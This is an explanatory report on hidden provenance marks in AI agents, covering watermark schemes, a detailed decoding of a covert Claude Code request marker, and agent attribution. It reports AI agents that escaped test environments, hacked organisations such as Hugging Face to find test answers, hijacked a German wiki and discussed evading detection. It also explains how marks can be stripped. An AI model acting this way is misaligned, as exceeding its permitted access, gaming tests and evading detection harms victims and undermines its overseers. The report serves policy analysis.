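# Hidden Provenance Marks in AI Agents: Tracing Misuse and Keeping Users' Trust

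## What a hidden provenance mark is and who can read it

A provenance mark is a signal that a developer places in a system's output, requests or actions so that someone can later tell where they came from. Many colour laser printers have left such marks on paper since the 1980s, and several AI companies are now adding them to text. AI agents are a harder case. They are language models that run in a loop with tools such as a browser, a command line or a messaging account, so they can carry out long tasks with little supervision. When an agent damages somebody else's system, the owner often cannot find out whose agent it was.

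Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had this problem in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described an intrusion run entirely by an autonomous agent. From a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, the company had worked out which credentials the agent had touched, but it did not know which model was behind the agent. It could have been a commercial model whose safety rules someone had bypassed, or an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. Five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI announced that the models were its own. They had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. The attack had begun on 9 July, by the timeline in Fortune (2026), so twelve days passed before the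 public learned whose agent it was.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem agent attribution, which means determining which operator deployed an agent, given something the agent did. The operator builds and runs the agent. The vendor hosts the underlying model and, in the case of OpenAI or Anthropic, also developed it. The victim has evidence of the harmful actions and the network traffic, but neither identifies the vendor. The vendor has detailed logs tied to accounts, but no efficient way to find the session a victim reports. Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that human intruders pose the same problem, but agents make it worse by acting at machine speed on many systems at once.

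Even a very small mark in the attack traffic could have joined the two halves. OpenAI was both vendor and operator, so Hugging Face would have known whom to call from a signal that meant only "OpenAI model". However, OpenAI would have had to mark its internal tests as well as its products, because the models included one it had not yet released. If an OpenAI customer had been running the agent, the same signal would have identified OpenAI but not the customer.

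### Keys and payloads

A mark's payload is the information it carries, measured in bits, and it determines how precisely someone can trace the mark to its source. Placing or reading the mark requires a secret called the key, so only parties who have the key can trace it.

Text is the clearest example of how a key works. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, chosen from a list of candidates. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual scheme, in which the key and the preceding words together seed a random number generator. The generator gives every candidate token a score, and the model favours tokens with high scores. In the simplest version, each token is either "green" (high) or "red" (low), and about half of the vocabulary is green at each step. The result looks like ordinary prose, but a reader with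 the key can recompute the colours and count the green tokens. An unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 140 is more than five standard deviations above that, too far for chance to be a plausible explanation.

The count shows only whether the mark is present. Researchers call such a mark zero-bit because it carries no other message. It is enough for a model-level mark, one that shows only which developer's model was involved.

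A user-level mark, whose payload someone can link to one account, session or customer, needs more bits. Each added bit doubles the number of possible payloads, so *n* bits allow 2ⁿ. Ten bits are enough for 1,024 corporate customers. Thirty bits allow 1,073,741,824 payloads, enough for a billion users. Recording the time to the second within a given year takes another 25 bits.

In practice, 30 bits would be too risky for a billion users. There are only 1.07 billion possible payloads, so about 93 per cent would be assigned to an account, and a random misreading would nearly always identify an uninvolved person. Such misreadings are one of two forms of false attribution, the other being deliberate forgery. With 40 bits, a random string matches an account only about once in 1,100 tries, so most misreadings can be recognised as errors. The risk of misreading is easy to overlook in the research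 literature. Gloaguen and colleagues object that most earlier studies measured accuracy only on texts already known to carry a mark, whereas most texts that an investigator meets carry none.

Prose can carry enough hidden data to identify a user. *WeaveMark* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) recovered a complete 32-bit message from 89.8 per cent of 200-token passages, each about the length of a long paragraph, compared with 20.8 per cent for an earlier scheme. An agent's actions can carry much less. *AgentMark* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) hid about 1.2 bits per step in an agent's choice of what to do next on simulated household tasks, and 0.49 on tasks that required software tools. At the lower rate, a 30-bit identifier needs about 61 steps. The tool tasks took about seven steps each, so an investigator would have to combine the logs of several tasks to recover one identifier.

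### Where the mark sits, what it identifies and who can read it

Marking schemes differ in four choices that the developer makes. The first is where to put the mark, which affects who can read it. A mark can sit in the request that the user's software sends to the developer, in the text or file that comes back, or in the agent's later actions. A mark in the request reaches the developer and any service that relays the traffic, but Hugging Face would never have seen one. A mark in text stays in the text when somebody copies it.

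When an agent acts, its software converts the model's text into structured commands, and most of the tokens that held a text mark are lost, according to *TRACE* (2026), a paper on marking agents' logs. Huang and colleagues give the example of a sentence about a user who bookmarks a travel post, of which the log may keep only "bookmarking" and "tagging". This loss has led to interest in behavioural watermarks, which lie in the agent's choices among acceptable actions. If an agent could just as well check the calendar or the inbox first, the key can determine which it checks. A developer can also attach a separate identifier to each action.

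Chocron and colleagues propose that an authority, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, plant a distinctive string in material the agent is about to read, such as the reference number RMA-7T4Q19 in a support message. The vendor would then search its logs for that string within a narrow time window and keep the request confidential from the operator. This is not strictly a provenance mark, because the signal goes into the agent rather than out of it, but it also depends on secrecy.

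The developer also chooses whether the mark identifies a model, a customer or a single session. To identify a user, the payload can carry a random session number instead of a name, provided that the developer keeps a table linking sessions to accounts. The user's privacy then depends largely on how long the developer keeps the table and who may consult it. Once the developer deletes the table, the number can no longer be linked to an account.

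Who can read a mark depends partly on its cryptography. The schemes from Gloaguen et al. and Huang et al. each use one secret key both to place the mark and to read it, so anyone given the key to check for marks could also forge them. A developer can avoid this by keeping the key and running a checking service, as Anthropic does for the watermark in text from its Claude models. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the organisations eligible to use the service, including regulators, law enforcement, news media and independent researchers.

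Digital signatures remove the difficulty by using a pair of keys. The sender signs with a private key, and anyone can use the public key to check the signature but not to produce one. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft for the internet's main standards body, applies this to web requests from agents and other automated programs. The cloud browser in OpenAI's ChatGPT Work already signs its requests this way, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*. A valid signature shows only that the signer holds the private key matching a public key published at a particular web address. It does not show who is operating the agent or whether they intend harm.

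### Imperceptible marks and undisclosed marks

The developer must also choose whether to tell users that a mark exists and, if so, whether to tell them what it contains. The word "hidden" causes confusion here because people use it to mean both imperceptible and undisclosed. A mark is imperceptible if a reader cannot notice it, and undisclosed if nobody has told the people whose work carries it that it exists. A developer can disclose an imperceptible mark or leave a noticeable one undisclosed.

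In the summer of 2026, Anthropic provided examples of both a disclosed and an undisclosed mark. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a mark that readers cannot see. It explains how the mark works and why the company is adding it, and states that the mark contains nothing about the user or the chat. Weeks earlier, a programmer who writes as Thereallo had taken apart Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and found a mark that the company had not told users about. *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (Thereallo, 2026) showed that, under certain conditions, the program changed the apostrophe and the date separators in a line stating the day's date. Four possible apostrophes and two possible separators make eight combinations, or three bits. The technique is steganography, the hiding of a message inside something that looks ordinary.

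The Claude Code marker was a covert mark, a provenance mark that the developer does not disclose to the people whose work carries it. Claude's text watermark is an announced mark, which readers cannot perceive but whose existence and purpose the developer has published. An open identifier is a mark that anyone can see or check, such as a signed request or the line naming the model as co-author that Claude Code adds by default to a commit (a saved change to a body of code). VelvetShark, a programming site, explains how to switch that line off.

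The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. A developer might announce that it marks outputs "to prevent abuse" without saying that the payload can be traced to an account, and a user who knew only the first fact could badly misjudge the risk of publishing a text. A mark can also become public knowledge without an announcement from its maker. The public has known since 2004 about printer tracking dots, which are tiny yellow dots that encode a printer's serial number and the time of printing, yet most manufacturers do not mention them in their support materials. A developer can also announce a mark without releasing the key, as Anthropic did when it published its method but kept the key private.

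| Example | Where the mark sits | What it identifies | Who can read it | What the developer tells users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printer tracking dots | The printed page | The device, with date and time | At first manufacturers and authorities; since 2005 also outsiders, for some printers | On most makes, nothing |
| Claude Code marker (2026) | The request to Anthropic | A type of connection: a Chinese time zone, or the address of a listed company, reseller or AI lab | Anthropic, and anyone who sees the raw request and knows the code | Nothing |
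| Claude's text watermark | The choice of words | Probable involvement of a Claude model | Anthropic and approved bodies | That it exists and what it carries |
| Co-author line | The message attached to a commit | The model, by name | Anyone with access to the code's history | Everything, in plain text |
| Signed web request | The header of a request to another site | The service, by web address | Any site | That the service signs, and how to check |

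### Three positions on covert marking

Supporters of covert marks argue that the people most worth tracing will remove or avoid any mark they know about. Opponents argue that developers should not put undisclosed signals into their customers' work, even for a good purpose. Others accept marking but want the developer to announce the mark or use an open identifier instead.

They disagree first on a factual question, how much less effective a mark becomes once people know it exists. An Anthropic engineer quoted by The Next Web (2026) said that the Claude Code marker was there to stop unauthorised resellers and to protect against distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. A reseller who knows that the signal is in an apostrophe can normalise the apostrophe. But Thereallo found the signal without any announcement, judged that a serious adversary could defeat it easily,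 and argued that Anthropic could "say so plainly" if it wanted to detect such traffic. Publicity may weaken a keyed watermark in a long text less, since knowing that the watermark exists does not reveal which words carry it.

People also disagree about what a developer owes its users. A coding agent reads private files and runs commands on its user's machine. Opponents argue that, given this access, any undisclosed signal is a breach of trust, whatever information it carries. Someone with a more moderate view might accept a mark that identifies only the model if users receive a general notice, but insist on full disclosure for a mark that can be traced to an account.

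The last difference is whom the mark should serve. A covert mark that only the developer can read helps the developer enforce its terms, but it would have left Hugging Face waiting for OpenAI to come forward. An open identifier lets the victim check for itself, provided that the operator has chosen to sign. Meunier and Major wrote their protocol for honest clients that want websites to recognise them, so an operator planning an attack has no reason to use it.

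## The hidden marker in Claude Code, April to July 2026

Claude Code runs on the user's own computer, so anyone with enough patience can take the program apart. On 30 June 2026, LegitMichel777, posting on Reddit, and Thereallo each reported finding a function that could alter the sentence "Today's date is 2026-06-30." before the program sent it to the model. Thereallo had opened version 2.1.196 to check how it treated private data. No other covert mark in an AI agent is better documented, because outsiders recovered the code that produced this one.

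### How the marker worked

With each request, Claude Code sends the model a system prompt, which contains instructions and background information, including the date. The ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL setting controls where the requests go. Most users leave it unchanged, so their requests go straight to Anthropic at api.anthropic.com. Others enter the address of a different server, which receives the requests and may pass them on. Both customers of unofficial resellers and ordinary companies do this. According to Penligent's *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did* (2026), Anthropic's documentation describes the setting as the way to connect Claude Code to a company gateway, which can control spending and keep records.

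The function read this setting first. If it was empty or held Anthropic's own address, the function returned the ordinary sentence and stopped. For any other address, it went on to make three checks:

1. whether the host name (the part of the address that identifies the server) was on a list of domains or belonged to one of them;
2. whether the host name contained any of 11 keywords, most of them names of Chinese AI labs or their services;
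3. whether the computer's time zone was Asia/Shanghai or Asia/Urumqi.

*Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers* (Schmalbach, 2026), an independent check of several versions of the program, found 147 entries in the domain list. They included large Chinese companies such as Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance, as well as sites with names like claude-opus.top that appeared to sell or relay access to Claude. The first entry was "cn", so every host under China's national domain matched. The keywords included "deepseek", "moonshot" and "xaminim", which is "minimax" spelled backwards. A keyword counted wherever it appeared in the host name, so a university server named after the minimax algorithm in game theory would also have matched.

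Anthropic had lightly scrambled both lists. It combined each character with the number 91 using an operation called XOR, then stored the result as a string of letters and digits. Applying XOR with the same number again restores the original characters. Because the program had to contain that number to read the lists, the scrambling could only hide the names from someone running a quick text search.

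The first two checks determined which of four apostrophes went into "Today's". The four are different characters in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, but they look almost the same in many fonts.

| Apostrophe | Unicode number | Host on the domain list? | Host contains a keyword? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ' | U+0027 | No | No |
| ’ | U+2019 | Yes | No |
| ʼ | U+02BC | No | Yes |
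| ʹ | U+02B9 | Yes | Yes |

The third check set the date separator, which was a slash for the two Chinese time zones and a dash for all others. The apostrophe therefore carried two of the payload's three bits, and the separator carried the third.

Schmalbach ran a reconstruction of the function on several addresses. For deepseek.cn with the time zone set to Shanghai, it returned "Todayʹs date is 2026/06/30." The apostrophe, U+02B9, means that the host is on the domain list (it ends in .cn) and contains a keyword ("deepseek"), and the slashes mean that the computer is on Chinese time. If 1 means yes and 0 means no, the payload for listed domain, keyword and Chinese time is 111. For proxyai.com, a listed host, and a computer in Berlin, the function returned the apostrophe U+2019 and a date with dashes, so the payload is 100.

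Payload 000 is the same ordinary sentence that users of the official address sent. A Berlin company with a gateway at its own unlisted address would therefore have gone through all three checks, and its requests would have carried no mark. If one of its engineers had travelled to Shanghai and their laptop had switched to local time, the slashes would have appeared.

### What Anthropic could learn from it

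The marked sentence went to whichever server the user had chosen. Anthropic received it only if that server forwarded the prompt unchanged, and Schmalbach did not capture live traffic to see how often this happened. A reseller has to forward the user's request to get an answer from Claude. But someone using Claude Code with DeepSeek's own models would have sent the marker to DeepSeek, not to Anthropic.

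A reseller forwards customers' requests to Anthropic from its own server, usually in a permitted country, so Anthropic can learn little about the customer from the request's internet address. The marker was potentially useful to Anthropic because the date line still carried two facts from the customer's own computer.

The marker's three bits could sort users into only eight groups, too few to identify anyone. However, Anthropic knew which account had made each request and could have added the marker's result to that account's record. In the code that Thereallo published, the same block of background information could include the user's email address in plain text. The function did not look up the user's internet address or check for a VPN, a service that disguises a user's location.

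Some press accounts made the marker sound broader than it was. NoCode.tech's *Claude Code Hid Invisible Watermarks in Every Prompt for 3 Months* argued that tools which generate no code have "nothing to watermark", as if the marks had been in Claude's code output. They were only in the request, so a customer's software never contained them. The title was also wrong about "every prompt", since the function did nothing when requests went to the official address. it-daily (2026) reproduced a post by the account International Cyber Digest that made a similar mistake by saying the program sent information about "every user".

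### Release, discovery and removal

Schmalbach found an ordinary date sentence in version 2.1.90 and the marking function in version 2.1.91. Anthropic released version 2.1.91 on 2 April without mentioning the function in the release notes, according to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* (2026). The function was still in version 2.1.196, which Anthropic signed on 29 June, so it had been on users' machines for about three months when LegitMichel777 and Thereallo described it.

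Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, answered on X. He gave resellers and distillation as the reasons for the marker, which he called "an experiment we launched in March". He wrote that the team had since introduced stronger measures and had "been meaning to take this down for a while", and that the next day's release would remove it.

On 1 July, Anthropic merged the change that removed the code, according to The Next Web's *Alibaba bans Claude Code after Anthropic is caught tracking Chinese users* (2026). Anthropic's notes for a release published that day, *v2.1.198*, list more than thirty changes, some as minor as how double-clicking selects a web address, but do not mention the marker.

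The marker had been in public releases for ten weeks by 12 June, when the US government suspended foreigners' access to some of Anthropic's models. The suspension therefore cannot have prompted the marker, although Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) suggested that it might have. Tom's Hardware's *China alleges that Claude Code contains backdoors, calls mechanism 'a serious threat'* (2026) also placed the start of the experiment in June. It reported that the tracking would stay in the program openly, although Shihipar had said that Anthropic was removing it.

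### Alibaba's ban and the Chinese government's warning

On 3 July, news organisations reported that Alibaba would ban its employees from using Claude Code at work from 10 July. Baptista and Pan (2026), in *Alibaba to ban Claude Code in workplace over alleged backdoor risks*, cited a source familiar with the matter and said the Chinese outlet Yicai had reported the ban first. An insider quoted in Caixin's *Alibaba Bans Staff From Using Anthropic AI Tools Over Security Concerns* (2026) described a wider ban that required staff to uninstall all of Anthropic's models and agent products and switch to Qoder, Alibaba's own coding assistant.

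The internal memo said that Claude Code carried "back-door risks" and that Alibaba had added it to a list of high-risk software. Alibaba also had other reasons to act. In June, Anthropic had accused operators linked to Alibaba of a very large distillation campaign. Alibaba's staff were also using a product that Anthropic barred them from using. Anthropic had complained in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that companies from restricted regions, including China, were getting access through foreign subsidiaries. Belanger's Ars Technica article *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic's anti-surveillance stance* (2026) reports that a source told Reuters Alibaba could face legal and compliance risks if Anthropic caught it breaking those terms. A tool that could report Chinese company addresses to Anthropic made that more likely. The ban is therefore weak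 evidence that the marker endangered Alibaba's data, but it suggests that Alibaba took the risk of detection seriously.

On 8 July, China's industry ministry, through its National Vulnerability Database, told organisations to uninstall versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 or upgrade. Reuters' *China issues backdoor security alert over Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026) reported the database's warning that the program could send users' location and "identity-related identifiers" to remote servers without consent. The published code supports only part of this. A time zone gives a rough indication of location, but the three-bit marker contained no identifier for a person. The email address in the same prompt would count as one, but it was not hidden in the marker.

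Anthropic then went somewhat further than Shihipar had, confirming that the mechanism checked the device's time zone and whether a request went through a domain tied to an unsupported region or a "known problematic entity" (AFP, *China warns of ‘security backdoor’ in Anthropic AI coding tool*, 2026). It called this a measure against abuse. *China Warns of "Backdoor" in Claude Code* (Bork, 2026) reports that a spokesperson also told the South China Morning Post that Anthropic had never permitted Claude Code's use in China. In that reply, Anthropic explained why it wanted to find these users but did not answer the complaint that the program had concealed what it was sending.

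It is doubtful that "backdoor" was the right word. In computer security it usually means a concealed way into a system, such as a secret password or a channel for remote commands. Penligent, which sells security tools, found no evidence that the marker gave anyone such access, or that it copied files or stole credentials. In *From Paper Preannouncement to Crossing the Line*, Antiy, a Chinese security company that is severely critical of Anthropic, confirmed through its own analysis of the program that the marker existed, but found too little evidence to call it spyware. Antiy preferred "backdoor risk", mainly because Claude Code has such wide powers on the user's machine. Cai Peng, a partner at the Beijing law firm Zhong Lun whom Bork quotes, thought the distinction hardly mattered because any Chinese company would find the location check an unacceptable security risk.

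### Whether Anthropic needed to hide it

The marker's technical critics objected to its disguise, but few disputed that Anthropic had a problem with resellers. Belanger reports that The Washington Post found subscriptions that can cost $100 a month on sale for as little as $12. Schmalbach listed pooled accounts, fraud and access from barred regions among the company's legitimate concerns, and Thereallo thought it reasonable to treat a known reseller's address as a warning sign.

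Anthropic had disclosed in general terms that it estimated users' locations. *Does Claude use my location?*, a help page for its consumer products, says that the company uses internet addresses "and other signals" to infer a user's country, and that users cannot turn this off. But someone who had read the page would have had no reason to expect a coding tool to compare their network settings with a hidden list of companies and encode the result in an apostrophe. Whether Anthropic needed consent to read the time zone is a separate legal question.

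Thereallo proposed a documented telemetry field instead. Telemetry is the technical data a program reports to its maker. A field labelled "gateway type", for example, would have carried the same information openly, and Anthropic could have announced it in the release notes. Penligent adds that a company's privacy staff could then have found, recorded and removed the field at their own gateway.

That last advantage is also the proposal's main weakness. A reseller runs a gateway too, and could delete the field or fill in a harmless value. Anthropic would then have detected only careless resellers. A reseller would at least have to discover a hidden signal before removing or changing it, and this one apparently went unreported for three months.

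But secrecy could only delay evasion. Thereallo noted that changing the host name or time zone, or modifying the program itself, was enough to defeat the marker. A reseller could even escape the domain check unknowingly, by moving to an unlisted domain for some other reason. Anthropic could have extended the list with each release, but resellers and customers had the code on their own computers, and anyone could compare one version with the next. A server-side check does not have this weakness, since outsiders cannot inspect it. Shihipar did not say whether the "stronger" measures that replaced the marker were server-side.

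Schmalbach suggested a compromise in which Anthropic would tell users that prompts might include routing information. It could have done so without publishing the list or the encoding. Resellers would then have known to look for a signal, and they would probably have soon found a three-bit code in a single fixed sentence. But nobody could have accused the company of tracking users in secret.

Thereallo also argued that the feature mostly punished "normal developers doing weird but legitimate things". This seems too strong. A developer outside China who used an ordinary company gateway would normally have sent the unmarked sentence, and nobody has shown that Anthropic penalised the people whose requests did carry a mark. LegitMichel777's Reddit post, as quoted by The Decoder, called the secret transmission of users' data "a fundamental violation of user trust". This objection is stronger because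 it does not depend on who was affected. If a company will hide one harmless signal in a program with such wide access, users have less reason to believe that it will not hide something worse.

### What remains unpublished

Malwarebytes noted on 7 July that Anthropic had not published a detailed account of the feature. Anthropic's statements to the press that week describe the marker's purpose and inputs, but not what happened after a marked request arrived. Penligent lists other unanswered questions, including how long Anthropic kept the results and whether the documented setting for turning off Claude Code's telemetry also turned off the marker. Antiy thought it plausible that Anthropic's servers used the marks to block users or give them a weaker model, but could not verify this from the program alone.

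Anthropic has also not said how many accounts the marker flagged, or how many of those belonged to resellers. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether three months of secrecy helped the company stop any abuse, or how often the marker flagged the wrong accounts.

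## The case for hidden marks: tracing misuse to its source

Anthropic has published no evidence that its marker caught anyone, so the case for hidden marks rests on more general arguments. Supporters want to trace the operators who would be the first to delete a visible label. A hidden mark keeps working until somebody finds it, and by then the developer may have identified the worst offenders.

US government agencies have used the same reasoning to recommend a different measure. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of training their models on the outputs of American ones. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies advised developers to give suspected distillers worse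 answers, for instance with shallower reasoning, without telling them. An account holder who knew about the change could look for a way around it. The agencies did want developers to be open with safety researchers and outside evaluators.

The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that these customers are only under suspicion. A wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. Supporters of covert marks can reply that a mark is milder because it leaves the service much as it was, so an innocent customer loses nothing until the developer acts on what the mark seems to show.

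### What secrecy gains and how long it lasts

The value of a hidden mark depends on how long it stays hidden. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 operators start misusing a developer's agents every month. An announced mark catches the 20 who don't bother to remove it, and a hidden one catches 90. If someone exposes the hidden mark after three months, about as long as the Claude Code marker lasted, it will have caught 210 more operators than the announced one (70 a month). From the fourth month, both catch 20 a month. Developers have not published the real numbers, so outsiders can't say how many operators would remove an announced mark or how soon they would find a hidden one.

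The NSA, CISA and FBI report that Chinese distillers check the quality of the answers they receive to detect countermeasures, and automatically switch to another route when a developer blocks one. The organisations a developer most wants to catch may therefore be the quickest to find a hidden mark.

A developer also gives away the secret by acting on it. If it bans every account whose requests carry a certain signal, a reseller can compare the banned accounts with the remaining ones and work out what the banned ones had in common. If the developer accuses someone in court, the accused will ask to see the evidence. The developer can wait to gather more information, but the abuse continues in the meantime.

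A completely secret mark can help a developer catch people who are already misusing its agents, but it cannot deter people who have never heard of it. Deterrence is still compatible with some secrecy. Because the agencies published their advice, distillers now know that any answer might be deliberately poor, but not which ones are. SecureWorld points out that honest customers who use the models heavily may now have the same worry. A developer could similarly announce that its agents leave marks and keep the details secret, but the marks would then no longer be covert.

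### Who knew what about the 2026 intrusions

The evidence that attribution fails today is strong, and most of it comes from the summer of 2026. Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion on 16 July, three days after the attack ended, according to the timeline in Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). OpenAI had the logs that would have identified the attacker, but it did not connect them with Hugging Face until 20 July, a day after the alert that led to the discovery, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face learned only that week that OpenAI was responsible, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue*. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) added that its models had also got into four accounts on four other services, and that it was still notifying the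 owners.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review, begun on 23 July, of 141,006 test runs. By the next day, the company had found three cases, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic sent notifications on 27 July, and the two organisations it reached had not noticed the intrusions. It had not yet reached the third when it published the findings on 30 July, according to The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents*.

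The review had also missed a fourth intrusion, from January. Anthropic found it in August, in a batch of transcripts that its search had overlooked, while preparing transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The company had therefore held a record of the intrusion for at least six months without knowing it. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the model had gained administrator-level access and read an individual's personal information. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the company found no further cases as serious as these four.

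OpenAI may have known that its agents were editing a German wiki and kept quiet. The agents began editing DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, in May and made more than 15,000 edits. Outside researchers discovered the edits in late August. Seetharaman and Satter broke the story on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, citing two people who said OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after that report and did not say when it had found out (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). The European Commission said on 7 September that it had received a report from OpenAI, but would not say when. As of 9 September, OpenAI had still not contacted Helmut Leitner, who hosts the wiki, according to Satter and Seetharaman in *OpenAI’s rogue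 agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*.

### Deliberate misuse by customers

In all of these intrusions, the developer ran the agents itself. When a customer runs them, the developer has an account record, but the customer may have given false details.

Sometimes the developer's records are enough to trace misuse without a hidden mark. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying affected organisations. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that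 the Chinese state had sponsored the group. Because Anthropic detected the activity on its own service, it did not need a mark to know that the model was Claude.

Distillers are harder to identify because they spread their requests over many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese labs of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for a business customer. The labs used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

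Anthropic nevertheless named the labs with high confidence, without citing a hidden mark as evidence. It compared internet addresses, infrastructure details and metadata, the technical information that accompanies each request. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. The metadata led Anthropic to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot.

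Supporters of covert marks could answer that this kind of evidence may not last. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe third-party services that automatically disguise users' metadata, and resellers that distillers use to "undermine traceability". If resellers learn to remove every identifying detail they know about, a developer may need a hidden mark to trace misuse.

### What a mark would have added

Developers already keep account records and logs, and these usually contain far more than a mark could. A log can show the operator's instructions and each action the agent took. A mark carries a few dozen bits at most and is useful mainly for finding the right log. The cases differ in how much a mark would have helped.

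| Case | What identified the source | What a mark could have added |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | An alert at OpenAI, three days after Hugging Face's disclosure | The developer's name, several days sooner |
| Four Claude intrusions | Anthropic's searches of its own transcripts | Little, unless an outsider had noticed something to check |
| German wiki | Usernames, server addresses and visits to the site by OpenAI staff | Firmer evidence for the researchers, if they could read it |
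| Espionage campaign | Anthropic's monitoring of its own service | Little for Anthropic |
| Distillation accounts | Internet addresses, metadata, payment methods | A clue to the customer behind a reseller |

A mark helps most when the evidence is found outside the developer's systems. If the major developers had marked their agents' traffic, Hugging Face could have sent each of them a sample, and the developer whose key detected the mark could have replied the same day. If the mark had also carried a session number, that developer could have used it to find the transcript. Twenty-nine bits can number all 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched, since 2²⁹ is about 537 million, but guarding against reading errors would take a few more.

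Such a number is useless until someone outside has noticed a problem. The organisations that Anthropic contacted in July had not, so they would have had no reason to ask for a check. One of the three intrusions was a partial exception. In it, Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's security systems removed it. PyPI therefore had access to a suspicious file. A mark in the code could have linked the file to Claude, and perhaps Anthropic would have been alerted before its review in July.

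The 2026 intrusions are weaker evidence for secrecy than for marking. The operators were OpenAI and Anthropic, and neither had any reason to strip a mark from its own test traffic, so an announced mark would have helped Hugging Face as much as a covert one. The agents themselves might have tried to remove a mark they knew about, since some of those on the German wiki discussed how to evade detection. But the usual argument for secrecy concerns human operators who want to avoid being caught, and the espionage and distillation cases are the relevant evidence about them.

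Resold accounts are the best argument for a hidden mark. If a reseller opens an account under a false name, a mark that contains the account number leads only to that name. The mark has to carry information from the real customer's side, as the Claude Code marker did with the time zone and the address of the server. Even then, it can help trace only people who use the developer's own program, and a lab that collects answers with its own script would never send it. Marks in the answers would cover these labs too, and could show which account had produced a text that later appeared in somebody's training data. But the investigator would first need to see the training data, and would still have to find out who was behind the account.

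A mark might also settle some disputes about who was responsible. The Next Web reports that Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the US agencies' allegations as an attack on China's AI development. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's metadata, but an independent body could check a mark. A sceptic could still reject the result if Anthropic held the only key, because Anthropic could have used that key to fake the mark.

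### When the developer does not tell the victim

The German wiki is a harder case for supporters of covert marks. The researchers who traced the edits had only indirect clues. About half of the usernames suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anybody could have chosen them. Many of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other companies. The researchers gave more weight to repeated visits to the site by OpenAI employees after the episode. In the following days, they and other investigators looked elsewhere for identical strings, similar usernames and the same obscure questions, and found traces on more than ten further sites. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18, and the group that had first reported the wiki edits counted 23.

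A keyed mark would have been better evidence than any of these clues if the researchers could have had it checked. If only OpenAI could have read it, the researchers would have had to ask OpenAI, whose officials already knew about the incident, according to Reuters' sources. Leitner would have learned nothing from the mark, and OpenAI would have had one more piece of information it could withhold.

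Developers also have reasons to stay silent. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that by the end of September, OpenAI was facing a lawsuit over its agents' attacks. The law on who is liable for an autonomous agent was unsettled. A company that recognises its own mark in a victim's logs may have found evidence against itself. It could give a regulator or an independent laboratory the means to check for the mark, which would make it harder for the company to stay silent. However, the mark becomes harder to keep secret with each additional party that can read it, and a victim can request a check only if it knows that such marks exist.

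### Open-weight models

If the attacker had used an open-weight model, as Hugging Face at first thought possible, a mark would probably not have helped. The developer of a hosted model can mark all its output because the model runs on the developer's own servers. A watermark such as Claude's is an extra step in choosing each word, and someone running their own copy of an open-weight model can use software that leaves that step out.

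These users also need no account with the developer, and the developer has no log of what they do. Marks are therefore easiest to avoid when there are no account records to use instead. Hugging Face valued this privacy when it investigated the attack. After commercial models refused to process the attacker's commands, it ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, and none of the data left its systems. An attacker can get the same privacy by running an open-weight model on their own machines.

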